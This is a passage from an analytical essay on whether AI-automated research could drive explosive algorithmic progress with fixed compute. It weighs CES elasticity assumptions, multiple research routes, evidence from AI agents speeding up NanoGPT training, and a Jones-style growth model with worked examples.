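Davidson's final argument in the Forethought analysis is that a CES function with a low sigma assumes that the scarcest input limits research. He suggests that AI research may have several independent routes to better systems, and that only one needs to avoid the compute bottleneck. Besides smaller and better-designed experiments, he mentions better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and a data flywheel, in which AI systems produce data that improve their successors. Laboratories would put their abundant labour into whichever route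 used it best, much as firms in Jones's theory adopt new production methods in the long run.

Work that needs no experiments can become the main source of research effort even if it contributes little today. Suppose that 90% of today's research effort comes from work that combines labour and experiments with a sigma of 0.5 and equal weights, while 10% comes from work that needs only labour. If labour rises a hundredfold in both and experiment compute stays fixed, the work that uses experiments not quite doubles, while the labour-only work rises a hundredfold. Total research effort is then almost 12 times today's, and about 85% of it comes from the labour-only work.

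The result assumes that the labour-only route never runs into diminishing returns. If its output rose only with the square root of labour, total research effort would be 2.8 times today's. A single route could also produce just a growth spurt of the kind described earlier, if it runs out of improvements or has to wait for progress on other parts of training.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which current AI agents met rapidly diminishing returns when they tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Experiments on a model this small are cheap, so a shortage of compute should matter less than it does at the frontier. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People continued to find improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.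 The agents' result comes from a single run, and better agents may not level off so soon, but the test shows that cheap experiments alone don't guarantee continued progress.

Data may be the most promising alternative. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They expect better filtering of pretraining data to give a one-time boost, but think that AI systems could help design reinforcement learning environments for later models. Generating the data and checking that training on them helps would still take compute. The argument that there are many routes is therefore a good reason not to apply one low sigma to all of AI research, but nobody has yet identified a route that needs little compute and can sustain progress for several orders of magnitude.

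### A model without a separate sigma

An online essay about automated research with constant compute proposes replacing the CES function with a model in the style of Charles Jones's work on innovation. With exponents p for compute and q for labour, its starting point is

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × K^p × L^q

The essay then lets better algorithms raise the productivity of both inputs. If effective compute grows as A^η and the effectiveness of AI researchers as A^δ, the equation becomes

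dA/dt = θ × A^φ × (A^η K)^p × (A^δ L)^q

If the compute for experiments and for running AI researchers is constant, only A changes. Growth is then explosive if φ + ηp + δq is above 1.

The essay moves away from CES mainly because a CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment. Even if extra labour would barely speed up research this month, better algorithms could make the same chips and researchers more productive next year. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of sigma are a further reason to look for another approach. The essay acknowledges that a CES function can be part of a Jones-style equation, as it is in the calculations above.

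The essay doesn't predict whether an explosion will happen. In other fields, new discoveries tend to make later ones harder, so phi is negative, and an explosion would require unusually large values of the other parameters. According to the essay, the most important unknown is probably delta, the effect of better algorithms on AI researchers, and the feedback will probably weaken as algorithms approach the physical limits of the chips. The essay leaves out the possibility that more compute might allow entirely new kinds of experiment.

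Multiplying powers of compute and labour sets sigma to 1, so the result still depends on an assumption about sigma. Suppose that phi is 0, p and q are both 0.5, and eta is 0.4, close to the estimates from scale-dependent progress. Growth is then explosive if delta is above 1.6, which AI researchers might achieve by becoming more capable as well as more numerous. With a sigma of 0.5 and the same other assumptions, no value of delta would make growth explosive, because research effort would eventually grow only as fast as the number of experiments. Both cases include feedback over time, so the more favourable result comes from the higher sigma.
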